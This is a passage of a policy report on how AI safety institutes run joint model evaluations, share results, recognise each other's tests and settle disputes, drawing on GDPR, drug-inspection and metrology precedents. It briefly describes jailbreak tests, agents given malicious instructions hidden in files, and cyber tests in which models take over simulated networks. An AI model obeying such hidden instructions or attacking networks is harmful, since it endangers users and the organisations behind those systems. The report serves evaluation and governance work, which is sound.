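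The second exercise mainly tested safeguards. Institutes translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards), and Singapore ran them in all ten languages. A separate model graded the replies, then people who knew each language graded them again. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the human and automatic grades differed for 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but for no more than 5% in four of the languages.

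On one set of 400 prompts, the Japanese institute's reviewers judged 81 of a model's replies unacceptable, and the grading model caught 41 of them. An institute that relied on the automatic grades would have reported a failure rate of about 10%, half the rate the reviewers found. Across the languages, the grading model most often went wrong when a reply opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The reviewers could see the automatic grades while they worked, which may have pulled them towards agreement, so the true gap could be wider.

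Translation also caused differences. In one Malay prompt, "Hello" became "Helo", and the model refused a harmless translation task because it did not recognise the word. Another prompt tested copyright protection with T. S. Eliot's poems, which have been out of copyright in Canada since 2016 but remain protected in Britain. The Canadian and British institutes could therefore correctly give the same reply different grades.

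For the cybersecurity half, the members agreed on prompts and software before they started. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved the time the teams had spent reconciling their results in November.

The third exercise tested AI agents. The Network published it on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In the strand on fraud and data leaks, agents with simulated tools received harmful requests, harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, and harmless requests that were easy to handle unsafely. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that one agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the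 other about 23%.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without the transcripts. An agent also failed a harmless task if it refused or could not work its tools, so the pass rate mixed safety with competence. Both agents scored higher in Farsi than in English when the user meant no harm, even if a file contained a malicious instruction. The Canadian reviewers thought the agents were less able to carry out the hidden instructions in Farsi, since their tools failed much more often in that language. They expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A government that saw only the scores might have concluded that the safeguards were stronger in Farsi.

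In the cybersecurity strand, three institutes ran two open models, labelled E and F, and changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made little difference, but some less obvious choices mattered. Of the 79 tasks in one benchmark, Model F solved 45 on some attempts but not others. An institute that counts a task as solved after one success in ten would therefore report a much higher score than one that averages all the attempts. Some tasks were also faulty. One told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and that mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

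Even the write-up contains an error that a reader could catch only by checking the detailed results. Those results show that Model E got worse as the testers raised its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, while Model F hardly changed. The summary of key findings swaps the two models, so a tester who relied on it would have tuned the wrong one.

Seah and colleagues also found that doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Stopping at 2.5 million made sense for those models, but nine months later Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Shared methods need a date and a description of the models they were based on.

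### The best-practice document of July 2026

The Network turned some of these lessons into written guidance. NAAIMES wrote it for outside evaluators and limited it to automated tests, in which software, often another model, does the grading. The guidance does not cover tests of agents and safeguards or the interpretation of results, so it is only indirectly useful for a test like Zero Energy.

It separates how evaluators grade a model's output from how they get the model to produce it. The grading should be the same for every model. The prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. By that rule, the institutes' gap on the reading test was acceptable as long as they reported their prompts. The maths gap was partly an error, because the software had read the answers differently.

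Evaluators should also use separate questions for tuning and for the reported score. If a team rewrites its prompt ten times while watching the score on the same questions, the final score partly reflects how well the prompt fits those questions. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, a team might explore with 5, tune on 150 and report on 45. If the model gets 80% of the 45 right, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, which would hide a gap as large as the one in the maths test.

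The guidance on records is the most useful part for sharing. Evaluators should keep full logs of both the tested model and the model that graded it, and record the exact model version, the company serving it, the code version and all the settings. They should also label each run as debugging, tuning or final. This is roughly the information the three institutes needed in November 2024 to find their mistake. But the document concerns what evaluators keep, so an institute could follow all of it without sharing its logs with anyone.

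The Network built the guidance on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on automated benchmarking. NIST describes its practices as preliminary and addresses them to developers, companies using AI and outside evaluators. The guidance takes its three design principles (comparability, realism and cost control) from AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for detail, but adds more on elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation. The United States thus shaped the Network's methods even after skipping a joint test. The guidance links to the draft of AI 800-2, so its advice could differ from NIST's if later versions change.

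### How much to publish

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's list of open questions for the Network included what evaluators should and should not share. Members wrote several posts in response, and in its post the Canadian institute recommends being open by default and withholding selectively. At a minimum, evaluators should publish the purpose of a test, its method, the model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. Disclosing conflicts of interest matters for institutes that depend on developers' goodwill, but few test reports say much about them.

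The institute also wants a confidence interval with almost every score. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of about 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 is not clearly better. Two institutes that published these scores without intervals could appear to disagree when they do not.

A sharing policy would hold back dangerous datasets, details of successful attacks, and enough of the test items to keep them out of training data. Evaluators should still explain how they built and checked a secret dataset, and could publish invented examples instead of real ones. How much they disclose would depend on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as the Network's members could get the sensitive parts under controls, and the developer might need everything to fix any problems found.

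In March 2025, Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposed how the British and American institutes, which have the most information to share, should decide what to give the rest of the Network. They should consider whether the information might be proprietary and whether a leak could speed up AI development or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is no, they should share it with the whole Network. These "no brainers" include evaluation standards, software and definitions of incidents. If either answer is unclear, they should decide case by case, as with detailed evaluation methods and results on released models. If either answer is yes, they should not share with the Network by default, though they might share with a trusted ally. This "high trust" group includes results on unreleased models.

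Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could produce a research monoculture, in which every institute adopts the same methods and nobody checks them. A larger problem is that the proposal withholds results when they are most useful to other governments. Britain faced this problem in September 2026, when the United States wanted to test models first. A scheme that the stronger institutes design for their own convenience may no longer suit them a year later.

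### The commitments of late 2026

On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. In the text from the Dutch government, they agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could hold attack-testing protocols, benchmarking tools and test results. They also recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents, but promise only to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

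The signatories did not define "non-sensitive", name anyone to run the repository or set a date. Canada's signature illustrates the difficulty, because its institute advises evaluators not to make public anything that would help people misuse a model, and a detailed attack-testing protocol could help them do so.

Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed, out of the Network's ten members. The United States, the EU, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea did not, although Finland and the Netherlands signed individually. Singapore's absence is awkward because it helped lead all three joint tests, and the United States' because most leading developers are based there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers did not. Governments that did not sign could still use the common format. The Network could make that easier by offering its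 own template to the signatories, so that its members do not end up with two templates.

The other new commitment concerns the most sensitive information. On 13 October, the United Kingdom and Canada renewed their institutes' 2024 partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on the capabilities of frontier models and on evaluation methods, and says the two governments will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Sensitive reporting will go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades.

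Five Eyes intelligence channels have secure computers, vetted staff and an established rule against passing on another country's intelligence without its consent. The Network has none of these. But six Network members (the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) are outside the Five Eyes, while New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes but not the Network. A warning sent through these channels about a model could therefore reach New Zealand before Japan, even though Japan has an institute that could check it.

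### Sharing before anyone has reached a conclusion

Article 61 of the GDPR requires European privacy regulators to share information with each other. A regulator must answer another's request for help without undue delay and within a month at the latest. It may refuse only if the request is outside its powers or complying would break the law, and it must give reasons. A late answer creates the presumption of urgency that helped Norway in its dispute with Ireland over Meta.

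The authorities exchange requests and drafts through the Internal Market Information System, a secure EU network that other kinds of regulator also use. It records each cross-border case, including the lead authority and the others concerned. The authorities also use it to send informal requests, which have no legal deadline, far more often than formal ones. The deadline for formal requests seems to matter mostly as a fallback when the informal approach fails.

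These duties have not always produced early discussion, because a lead authority could answer every request without sharing its thinking until it had a complete draft. For example, the Irish regulator's inquiry into a data breach at Twitter, which began in January 2019, examined whether the company had reported and documented the breach properly. When the other authorities saw the draft decision in May 2020, some objected that Ireland should also have considered whether Twitter had kept the data secure. The EDPB concluded in November 2020 that the inquiry had not gathered enough facts to establish whether Twitter had committed these further violations.

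The EU's new procedural regulation, which applies from April 2027, tries to get authorities to have this argument earlier. Once the lead has a preliminary view, it must normally send the others a summary of key issues, which covers the main facts, the rules the company may have broken, any difficult legal or technical questions and the measures the lead is considering. The others then have a few weeks to comment. No authority has used the procedure yet, so there is no evidence on whether it reduces disputes. The reasoning is persuasive, though, because widening an inquiry in its third month only means asking more questions, whereas after the draft the lead would have to reopen the inquiry, hear the company again and admit that the first version was incomplete.

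The same applies to testing a model, where the evidence disappears faster. If one institute publishes a finished report and another replies that the tests' computing budget was far too small, the first may no longer have access to the model, or the developer may have updated it. The first institute's director may also have briefed a minister on the result. In November 2024 the three teams compared logs before they had a result to defend, so Singapore could correct its score without embarrassment.

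Early sharing can also deprive the Network of a second opinion, because an institute that hears another's view first may simply adopt it. The Network had a similar problem with its human graders, and after the second joint test, members kept the automatic grades separate from the sheets that the graders filled in. Institutes could follow the same principle by exchanging settings, logs and open questions as soon as they have them, but writing down their own interpretation of the results before seeing anyone else's.

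### A tiered scheme for the Network

A workable scheme could combine the Canadian institute's idea of different audiences with Thurnherr's question about the effects of a leak. It would also need deadlines and a rule on resharing. Cybersecurity teams already use such a rule, the Traffic Light Protocol, which marks each document with a colour showing how widely recipients may share it.

| Tier | Material | Who sees it | When | Passing it on |
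|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Templates, general methods, harmless code, scores and settings for released models | Anyone | Methods when ready; scores within a month of the model's release | No limit |
| Network | Sample test items, transcripts without dangerous details, draft reports on released models | Staff of all ten institutes | At least two weeks before publication | Outside the institutes only with the author's consent |
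| Restricted | Dangerous test items, full transcripts, results on unreleased models | Institutes that test the same risk and have signed a confidentiality agreement; the developer, for results on its own model | Summary by the fifth working day of testing; full results when the lead's time runs out | Named staff only; anything further needs written consent from the author and, for trade secrets, the developer |
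| Access | The model itself and the developer's technical secrets | Institutes with their own agreement with the developer | During the agreed test period | None |

In the earlier example, CAISI receives a model on Monday 1 March 2027 and tests it alone for ten working days. On Friday 5 March, CAISI sends a one-page summary to AISI and the Japanese institute, which have signed the confidentiality agreement. CAISI reports that the model broke into a simulated network in two of four attempts, states the computing budget, and lists what it has not yet tried. AISI replies on Tuesday that similar models did much better with a larger budget, which leaves CAISI three days to try one. The other seven members learn only that a cyber test is under way and when to expect the results.

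Every restriction on a document should have an expiry date, because officials rarely go back to remove a label. Results on an unreleased model could move to the Network tier on the day the model is released, and details of a software flaw could move once most users have installed the fix. An institute that finds such a flaw should tell the software's maker at once, whatever the tier.

Membership in the restricted tier should depend on the agreement and on expertise, so that Japan or France could join without belonging to the Five Eyes. Some findings will still go only to intelligence allies. The institute could then write a second version without the secret details, as intelligence agencies often do for wider circulation, so that the other members at least know which model and kind of risk to investigate.

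Before institutes first share methods or results, each should tell the others what its country's freedom of information law could force it to release. An institute that cannot promise secrecy could still read restricted material on the sender's computers, without keeping a copy.

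## Accepting another institute's results without repeating the tests

An institute that has read another's results must decide whether to rely on them or run the tests again. Repeating every test would use up staff time and the short period that developers allow before a release, but relying on a careless test could be worse than having no test at all. Governments faced this choice over food, medicines and measuring instruments long before AI testing began. One answer is mutual recognition, an agreement to accept another authority's tests, inspections or approvals without repeating them.

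### A French liqueur and a German rule

In the 1970s the German retailer Rewe wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15–20% alcohol. German law required such liqueurs to contain at least 25%, so officials told Rewe it could not sell the drink. The German government argued, among other things, that weak liqueurs got people used to alcohol more easily than strong ones. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument because Germans could already buy many weak drinks and often diluted strong ones. It also said that a label showing the alcohol content would be enough to keep buyers from being misled.

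Under the European Court of Justice's 1979 Cassis de Dijon ruling, member states must normally admit goods lawfully made and sold in another member state. A state can refuse them only for a strong public reason, such as health, consumer protection, fair trading or effective taxation, and only if the restriction is necessary.

Under harmonisation, France and Germany would have had to agree on one minimum alcohol content for fruit liqueurs. Mutual recognition let both keep their own rules, but Germany could no longer apply its rule to French liqueur. It had to trust that French law protected drinkers well enough and that French officials enforced it. For goods such as medicines and cars, where mistakes can be fatal, EU governments have mostly been unwilling to rely on trust alone and have also harmonised the rules.

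National officials in the EU often kept asking importers for new tests, even though a court could overrule them. Since April 2020, an EU regulation has required an authority that blocks a product lawfully sold elsewhere in the EU to explain in writing which public interest is at stake and why its measure is proportionate. The Network could require an institute that refuses another's result to give the other members the same explanation.

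### Medicine factories

Drug regulators inspect factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines. American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023). The two sides agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections but never fully put the agreement into practice. A revised version took effect in November 2017.

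Each side first had to assess the other. The FDA asked whether each national inspectorate in the EU was "capable", meaning it had the legal power to inspect, managed conflicts of interest, had enough money and trained inspectors, and could act against bad products. An inspectorate did not have to copy the FDA's procedures. European inspectorates already audited one another, and the EU invited the FDA to watch. American officials first observed British and Norwegian auditors auditing Sweden's inspectorate, and had observed 13 more audits by March 2017, according to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA then assessed each country itself, using inspection reports, training records and conflict-of-interest rules.

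The FDA recognised EU member states gradually. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists seven current member states that the FDA recognised at the start, including France, Italy and Spain. The FDA recognised Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, in July. Only then could EU importers stop retesting batches of American medicines for people. For veterinary medicines, the FDA took from May 2023 to May 2026 to recognise all the member states.

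The Network's ten members would need 90 assessments if each assessed the other nine separately. Borrowing from the European audits, two institutes could instead audit a third while the others observed, so ten audits would cover every member.

Inspection reports contain trade secrets, which the FDA could not share with foreign governments without the manufacturer's permission until Congress changed the law in 2012. Before sharing them this way, the FDA must certify that the foreign government can protect the information, then get a written promise that it will. A safety institute would also need permission, from the law or from the developer, before it could send another institute a record detailed enough to rely on.

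The agreement leaves both sides several ways to protect themselves. The FDA uses only reports completed after a reference date that it sets for each authority. Both sides may still inspect any factory at any time, though they expect to do so rarely. Vaccines and plasma-derived medicines remain outside the agreement for now. The two sides have also widened the agreement slowly, and EU authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States, case by case, only since October 2025.

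Recognition covers inspectors' findings, and each side decides how to act on them. If European authorities issue a statement of non-compliance, the factory's products can no longer be sold in the EU. The nearest American equivalent, a Warning Letter, is only an advisory notice. If American and European inspectors reach different results at the same factory, the FDA advises them to discuss why, since each visit is a snapshot and one inspector may see what another missed.

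The FDA says duplicate inspections are now the exception and that it has moved inspectors to riskier factories. The agency is assessing itself, and it has set no target for how often it should rely on European inspection reports. Still, its agreement with the EU has lasted, though it took 21 years after it was first signed to cover human medicines from every EU country.

### Measurement laboratories

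Most industrial countries have a metrology institute that maintains the national standards for mass, length, time and other quantities. If two institutes disagreed about the kilogram, companies trading between their countries could not rely on each other's scales. In October 1999 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) established an arrangement under which the institutes recognise each other's standards and certificates. Of the three agreements, this one is the most similar to the Network because the institutes themselves are the signatories. According to the BIPM, the international bureau that supports the arrangement, they come from 64 member states, 36 associated states and economies, and four international organisations.

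An institute gains recognition only for the particular capabilities it claims, such as calibrating 20 kg weights to within a stated margin of error. *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, from Japan's national metrology institute at AIST, explains that an institute must support each claim by running a quality system, submitting to review by other institutes and taking part in comparison measurements. Approved claims then go into a public database.

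In a comparison, several laboratories measure the same object, and each reports a value and a margin of error. Austria's and Slovakia's institutes recently did this with 20 kg standards, and the BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* page announced the final report in November 2026. A common way to judge two results is to divide the gap between them by their combined margin, the square root of the sum of the squared margins. If the answer is 1 or less, the results agree within the margins the laboratories claimed. If it is more than 1, at least one laboratory has a problem with its measurement or has understated its margin of error.

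The same calculation works for AI evaluations. Suppose two institutes give the same model 200 short tasks, and it passes 60% in one test and 52% in the other. The 95% margins of error are about 6.8 and 6.9 points, which combine to 9.7. The 8-point gap divided by 9.7 is 0.8, which is below 1, so the results are compatible. With four times as many tasks, the margins would halve and the same gap would give about 1.6, so the institutes would have to find out what they had done differently.

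The Network's joint tests resemble these comparisons, but the institutes used them to improve their methods, not to decide who qualifies. To use them as an entry test, the Network would need a model that stays the same. One with published weights would work because every institute can run an identical copy, whereas a developer can change a commercial model at any time.

Unlike a 20 kg weight, which doesn't get heavier when a laboratory becomes better at weighing it, an AI model gets higher scores as testers improve their prompts. Testing a simple chatbot well is also little evidence that an institute can test an agent that works for hours. The Network would therefore need separate comparisons for separate skills, and would have to repeat them often.

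The metrologists' record suggests that rechecking existing claims eventually takes more work than recognising new ones. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016), a review of the arrangement, counted almost 1,400 comparisons and over 24,000 recognised capabilities. By November 2026 the BIPM's database held 2,076 comparisons and 26,448 capabilities. Comparisons had increased by nearly half and capabilities by about a tenth, presumably because institutes were mostly rechecking old claims.

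### IT security certificates

The Common Criteria arrangement covers products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory tests a product against published criteria, a national body certifies the result, and the other members accept the certificate. Some members only accept certificates, while others also issue them, after peers have examined how those members work. Cyprus joined as an accept-only member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

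Governments originally recognised one another's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. A level measures how thoroughly a laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. Higher levels require more judgement from evaluators, which made certificates from different countries hard to compare.

In September 2014 a new arrangement replaced the one from 2000. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's IT security agency, explains that members now recognise ordinary certificates only up to the second level. They also recognise certificates for products tested strictly against a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements and tests that experts from several countries write for one type of product. These profiles need regular revision. In late 2025, for example, the group responsible for drive encryption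 asked the public to comment on changes to individual tests.

Several European governments continued to accept each other's results at higher levels, up to the fourth in general and the seventh for smart cards and similar devices. Their laboratories had long experience with those products, and the governments worked together closely.

The Network should take the retreat of 2014 as a warning against starting too broadly. A claim that a model was "tested thoroughly for cyber risks" would be hard to recognise, because institutes may disagree about what counts as thorough. A claim that an institute "ran these 40 tasks, in this way, ten times each" would be much easier. The two classes of membership are less attractive, because they would label Kenya's institute a mere consumer of results, although it might be the best judge of fraud in Swahili. The metrologists' method of recognising each skill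 separately would let Kenya's institute accept AISI's cyber results while AISI accepted its fraud results.

### The federal clause in California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows one-sided recognition of federal rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal rule must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to the state. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025).

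A developer that wants to use a designated federal rule declares this to the office. From then on, meeting the federal rule counts as meeting the Californian one, and failing to meet it violates Californian law, for which the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million. Because the clause covers guidance documents, a developer could face a state penalty for ignoring otherwise voluntary federal advice. If the federal rule weakens, the office must withdraw the designation.

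This is a good way to avoid duplicate reports without giving up control, but there may be little federal oversight for it to apply to. In a November 2026 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Gavin Newsom accused the federal government of failing to create any meaningful AI oversight. The clause also excludes other states and foreign governments, so a developer that reports an incident to New York or the EU's AI Office still has to report it to California.

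The same question could soon arise for testing as well as incident reports. The November recommendations would require independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which provides for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. If California makes the testing compulsory, it will have to decide whether a test by CAISI or AISI counts. An equivalence clause like the one in SB 53, widened to include named foreign institutes, would be a simple way to accept those tests.

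### Data, analysis, conclusions and decisions

An institute that accepts another's result could be accepting the raw data, the analysis, the conclusion or the decision. In AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on the simulated network Zero Energy, the raw data are the logs of 12 runs, all of which ended in a break-in. The analysis uses those logs to estimate, with a margin of error, how often the model would succeed under the same conditions. The conclusion might be that the model makes attacks on real companies noticeably more likely. The decision might be to ask OpenAI for stronger safeguards before it releases the model.

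Institutes can accept each other's raw data now, at least for released models. The recipient must trust that the other institute ran the test it describes and has not left out inconvenient runs, but full logs make cheating or carelessness fairly easy to spot. The recipient can also redo the analysis itself.

An institute can accept another's analysis if the other has proved its skill in a comparison. The recipient then relies on choices it may not see, such as whether the tester discarded runs when the software crashed. This risk is modest for a well-understood benchmark, but for a new test of agents the recipient should also ask for the logs.

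Conclusions are much harder to accept because they depend on a risk model, which is a theory of how a model's behaviour would lead to harm. According to UK AISI's list of open questions, the Network's members have not agreed whether evaluations should use one. Zero Energy has already led to two fair interpretations of the same numbers. For now, an institute should treat another's conclusion as expert advice and write its own.

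Accepting another institute's test results is no reason to take release decisions away from national governments. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) treats safety thresholds for frontier models as standards that reflect the "risk appetite and values of like-minded actors". Even the EU and the United States, which inspect medicine factories by essentially the same quality standards, do not recognise each other's enforcement decisions, so it would be odd for the Network to begin with mutual recognition of release decisions.

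### A recognisable evaluation record

A common model identifier specifies the model's version, safeguards and tools. To accept the data and analysis as well, another institute would need the other information in the record below, which describes a hypothetical Model K.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model take over a small simulated company network that nobody is defending? |
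| Model | Model K, build 1.0, with the fingerprint of its weights |
| Safeguards | Cyber filters off |
| Tools | Command line; no internet |
| Elicitation | Standard prompts, refined for three staff days; 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts and results | 10 attempts, 2 full takeovers |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the success rate: 6% to 51% |
| Known problems | Testers restarted one attempt after a server failure |
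| Independence | The developer chose when to give access and commented on a draft |
| Date | 8–12 February 2027 |
| Expiry | 12 August 2027, or as soon as the weights change |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file of weights, and changing even one number in the file changes the code. Most institutes never hold the weights, so the developer would have to calculate the fingerprint, and this field still depends on the developer's honesty. The wide interval is also useful because it shows that ten attempts are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds one time in ten from one that succeeds almost half the time.

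Suppose Canada's institute accepts this record in March and, without running its own test, tells power companies that Model K can occasionally take over a poorly defended network. On 20 April the developer releases build 1.1, which has been trained further on programming tasks, under the same product name. The fingerprint no longer matches, so recognition ends that day. The institute tells the power companies that its advice applied to the old build and that nobody has tested the new one yet.

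In May AISI makes ten attempts with build 1.1, and seven succeed. The 95% interval for the success rate is now 40% to 89%, which overlaps slightly with the old one, so the two tests do not prove that the update made the model better at hacking. Recognition should therefore depend on whether the model has changed, not on proof that it has become more dangerous. Waiting for proof would have left the old advice in force during the weeks when it was most likely to be wrong.

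If the developer had changed only its cyber filters, this record would still have been valid, because AISI had tested the model with them off. A record of how well the filters worked would have expired. Keeping the two kinds of record separate therefore avoids a good deal of retesting.

Developers may make small changes to a model every few weeks, and a full retest each time would be impractical. Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer describes its changes, and the certifying body decides whether they are minor, so that the certificate can stand, or major enough to need another evaluation. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but lets large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. The Network should leave that judgement to the institute that ran the test, which could rerun a small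 sample of the original tasks and restore recognition within days if the results matched.

Expiry dates also matter for a model that hasn't changed, mainly when it failed the test. A success, such as taking over a network, proves that the model can do the task, but after a failure, a team with better prompts or a larger budget may get the same model to succeed next month. Even ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%. A record of failure should therefore expire sooner than a record of success.

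### What EU law allows

Among members, reliance has the clearest legal consequences for the EU, because its AI Office can fine developers. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods but does not require a European tester. The voluntary code of practice asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators alongside their own staff, with exceptions, for example if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code sets conditions on evaluators' expertise, information security and confidentiality, but not their nationality. A developer could therefore presumably use a test by AISI or CAISI as part of its evidence.

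That would not bind the Commission. The AI Office can still run its own evaluation, and Article 92 also lets it appoint independent experts to do so. The Act requires these experts to be competent, objective and independent of developers. The Commission could read a foreign institute's report and decide it need not repeat the work, but it would be using its discretion, not legally recognising the result.

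Article 39 of the Act lets testing bodies from a non-EU country assess high-risk AI systems for the European market if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet equivalent requirements. The Act provides no such formal recognition for frontier models.

Confidentiality could be an obstacle too. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of other countries under a suitable agreement. AISI and CAISI do not regulate anyone, so lawyers might dispute whether they qualify. A developer could avoid the problem by consenting to the exchange.

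### Proposals for AI, and the race to the easiest tester

*Looking ahead*, a 2025 paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, comes closest to describing the kind of recognition the Network could try. It suggests that the EU AI Office and AISI could align how they set and measure risk thresholds, aiming for "mutual risk measurement recognition", or, less ambitiously, only share their methods. The British and Canadian governments have promised something looser. The Cabinet Office says their October partnership includes work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good AI security practices, but the partnership does not commit either institute to accept the other's test results.

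*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes much further, proposing that an international agency certify each country's system for regulating frontier AI and that countries without a certificate be barred from importing advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to meet the standard, which the Network cannot offer. But the countries that control chip exports would have to give the agency a say over a valuable trade, and Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

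The most familiar objection to accepting another institute's results is that companies will seek out the easiest tester. The EU's system for certifying medical devices had this weakness. Manufacturers chose and paid private bodies to certify their devices, and a certificate from any one of these bodies allowed a device to be sold throughout the EU. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph offered some of them paperwork for a fictitious hip implant with serious design flaws, and one in Slovakia was willing to approve it. The EU responded by sending joint teams from several countries to inspect the certifiers.

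Safety institutes don't compete for fees, so the pressure on them is weaker, but they depend on developers' goodwill for access. A developer could also use a favourable record from one institute to turn the others away, and recognition would then reduce testing instead of saving effort. The members should therefore recognise only tests by institutes that the Network chose to run them, and state that recognition gives a developer no grounds to refuse another test. They should also register each test before it starts, so that a developer cannot quietly abandon one that is going badly.

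Institutes that rely on a single test also inherit its mistakes. Drug regulators deal with this by keeping the right to inspect for themselves, and the Network could go further by repeating a random sample of tests. For example, an institute might publish 20 records a year, five of them seriously wrong. If other institutes repeated one record in five, chosen at random, and every repeat of a faulty test exposed the fault, they would have about a two-thirds chance of catching at least one faulty record in the first year and nearly 90% over two years. They could accept the other four-fifths without repeating them, but developers would have to keep old builds available to testers for some months.

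## Resolving disagreements, with the GDPR's binding decisions

When institutes repeat a sample of each other's tests, some results will differ, and they will need a way to settle the difference. A similar problem arises under the GDPR when one national authority reaches a conclusion that others of equal rank reject. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) can then impose an answer by vote, though it has rarely had to.

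### From a draft decision to a binding vote

Article 60 of the GDPR governs the negotiation between authorities, and Article 65 governs the vote if the negotiation fails. The other authorities concerned have four weeks after receiving the lead authority's draft to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which the GDPR defines narrowly. The objection must dispute whether the company broke the law or whether the lead authority's proposed measures comply with it, and it must clearly show that the draft poses significant risks to people's rights. An objection based only on a preference for a larger fine doesn't qualify.

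If nobody objects in time, the draft binds all the authorities. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it sends out a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If the lead authority rejects the objection, or thinks it falls outside the definition, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2021 on the application of Article 65(1)(a) GDPR* (2023), the aim of the EDPB's decision is to resolve conflicting views on the merits, in particular on whether the company infringed the GDPR.

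The EDPB decides which objections meet the definition and rules only on those. It needs a two-thirds majority of its members, but if it can't reach one in time, a simple majority is enough, and the chair breaks a tie. The procedure therefore always produces a decision, whereas the EU committees that vote on weedkillers can end without one. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part but can't vote, so Norway had no vote on the Meta ban it had asked for.

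| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft decision | Lead authority | "Without delay" |
| Objection | Any authority concerned | Four weeks |
| Response to a revised draft | Any authority concerned | Two weeks |
| Referral to the EDPB | Lead authority | None |
| First vote, by two-thirds | EDPB | One month, or two if the case is complex |
| Second vote, by simple majority | EDPB | Two more weeks |
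| Final decision | Lead authority | One month after the EDPB's notification |

The EDPB addresses its decision to the authorities, not to the company. It can tell the lead authority to add an infringement or raise a fine, but that authority sets the exact amount and issues the final decision in its own name. The authorities cannot adopt a decision on the disputed matter while the EDPB is considering it.

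### Opinions and the 2024 opinion on AI models

The EDPB also issues opinions under Article 64, which usually answer a general question rather than decide a case against a company. Authorities must ask for one before certain steps, such as approving a corporate group's internal rules for sending data abroad. Any authority, the EDPB's chair or the Commission can also ask about a question that affects more than one country. The EDPB adopts opinions by simple majority, normally within eight weeks, which can be extended by six.

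Authorities must take "utmost account" of an opinion. If an authority doesn't follow the opinion, another authority concerned or the Commission can bring the matter to a binding vote under Article 65.

In 2024 regulators began to disagree about whether a language model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's regulator argued in July that it does not, and that a company could therefore lawfully use a model even if the developer had broken privacy law in training it. In September the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion, and the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December.

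The EDPB rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. An authority may treat a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of either extracting the personal data of people in the training set or obtaining it through queries, whether by accident or on purpose. The authority should examine the developer's evidence, including how well the model withstood known extraction attacks. Unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful too, depending on the circumstances, unless the developer has made the model anonymous.

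This ruled out Hamburg's position before an authority had spent years building a case on it. But two authorities could still apply the test to the same model and disagree about whether the remaining chance was insignificant. An opinion narrows the range of later disputes without settling them. The Network's best-practice document has a similar effect on disputes over test methods.

### How nine binding decisions changed outcomes

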